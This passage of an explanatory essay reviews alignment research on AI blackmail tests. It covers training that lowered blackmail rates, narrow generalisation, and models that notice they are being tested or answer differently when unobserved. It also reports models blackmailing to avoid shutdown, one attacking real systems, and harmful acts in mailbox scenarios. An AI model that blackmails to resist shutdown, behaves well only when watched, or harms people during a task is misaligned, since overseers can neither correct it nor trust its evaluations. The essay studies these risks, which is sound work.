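In another experiment, training a model on documents about those principles and on stories about admirable AIs lowered its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements of this kind also lasted through a later stage of training, in which developers reward good behaviour.

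Training a model directly on situations like the test was less useful, because it improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour in a broader set of checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost stopped blackmailing people, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that only some lessons carry over, and they admit that they don't fully understand why.

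To protect people under a dominant AI, the lessons would have to carry over much further. Going from giving advice to resisting temptation is a big step, but in both cases people can still correct the model. Nobody can safely test a model by giving it power that no one could take back. Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent AI remains an unsolved problem and that they don't yet know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

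The researchers' explanation for the original blackmail is a reason for concern. They think that when a model meets a situation its safety training didn't cover, it falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Absolute power over humanity would be extremely unfamiliar to a model, so if they are right, it might fall back on stories about such power, many of which end badly.

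The reasons a model gives for behaving well may also matter. After the training on advice, one model refused to blackmail Kyle partly because it would be "manipulative and unethical", and partly because the company's leaders had approved the shutdown. The first reason would still apply to a dominant AI, but the second depends on the AI respecting its superiors' decisions, and a dominant AI might not recognise any superiors.

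In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most current models seem pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about future models. He thought that if he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical human would want after ideal reflection.

### When models recognise a test

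A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would otherwise. In Lynch and colleagues' simulation of the disputed training, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test, and Gemini 3.5 Flash said so in 5. Models from other developers did so in at most 2. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model that never mentions a test may still have noticed one.

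This weakens favourable results in particular, because a model that behaves well because somebody might be watching is responding to *R*, the risk of punishment, which dominance would remove. The model in Anthropic's most worrying incident was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that nobody outside would see its answers, so what it said depended partly on its audience.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated version of that incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have been more careful with real people. But the original model had said the same thing while it was attacking real systems, so a model's statement that its surroundings are simulated is not strong evidence that it believes this.

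A low rate of harm can also mean that a model often never got as far as making a choice. In Jaipersaud and Creager's most realistic set-up, the model had to search a mailbox to discover that a harmful act would save its goal. It committed the act in 2.8 percent of runs, but in 84 percent it neither committed the act nor refused. Of the remaining runs, more than one in six ended in harm. A more capable model would probably find the information more often, so it could do more harm even with the same values.
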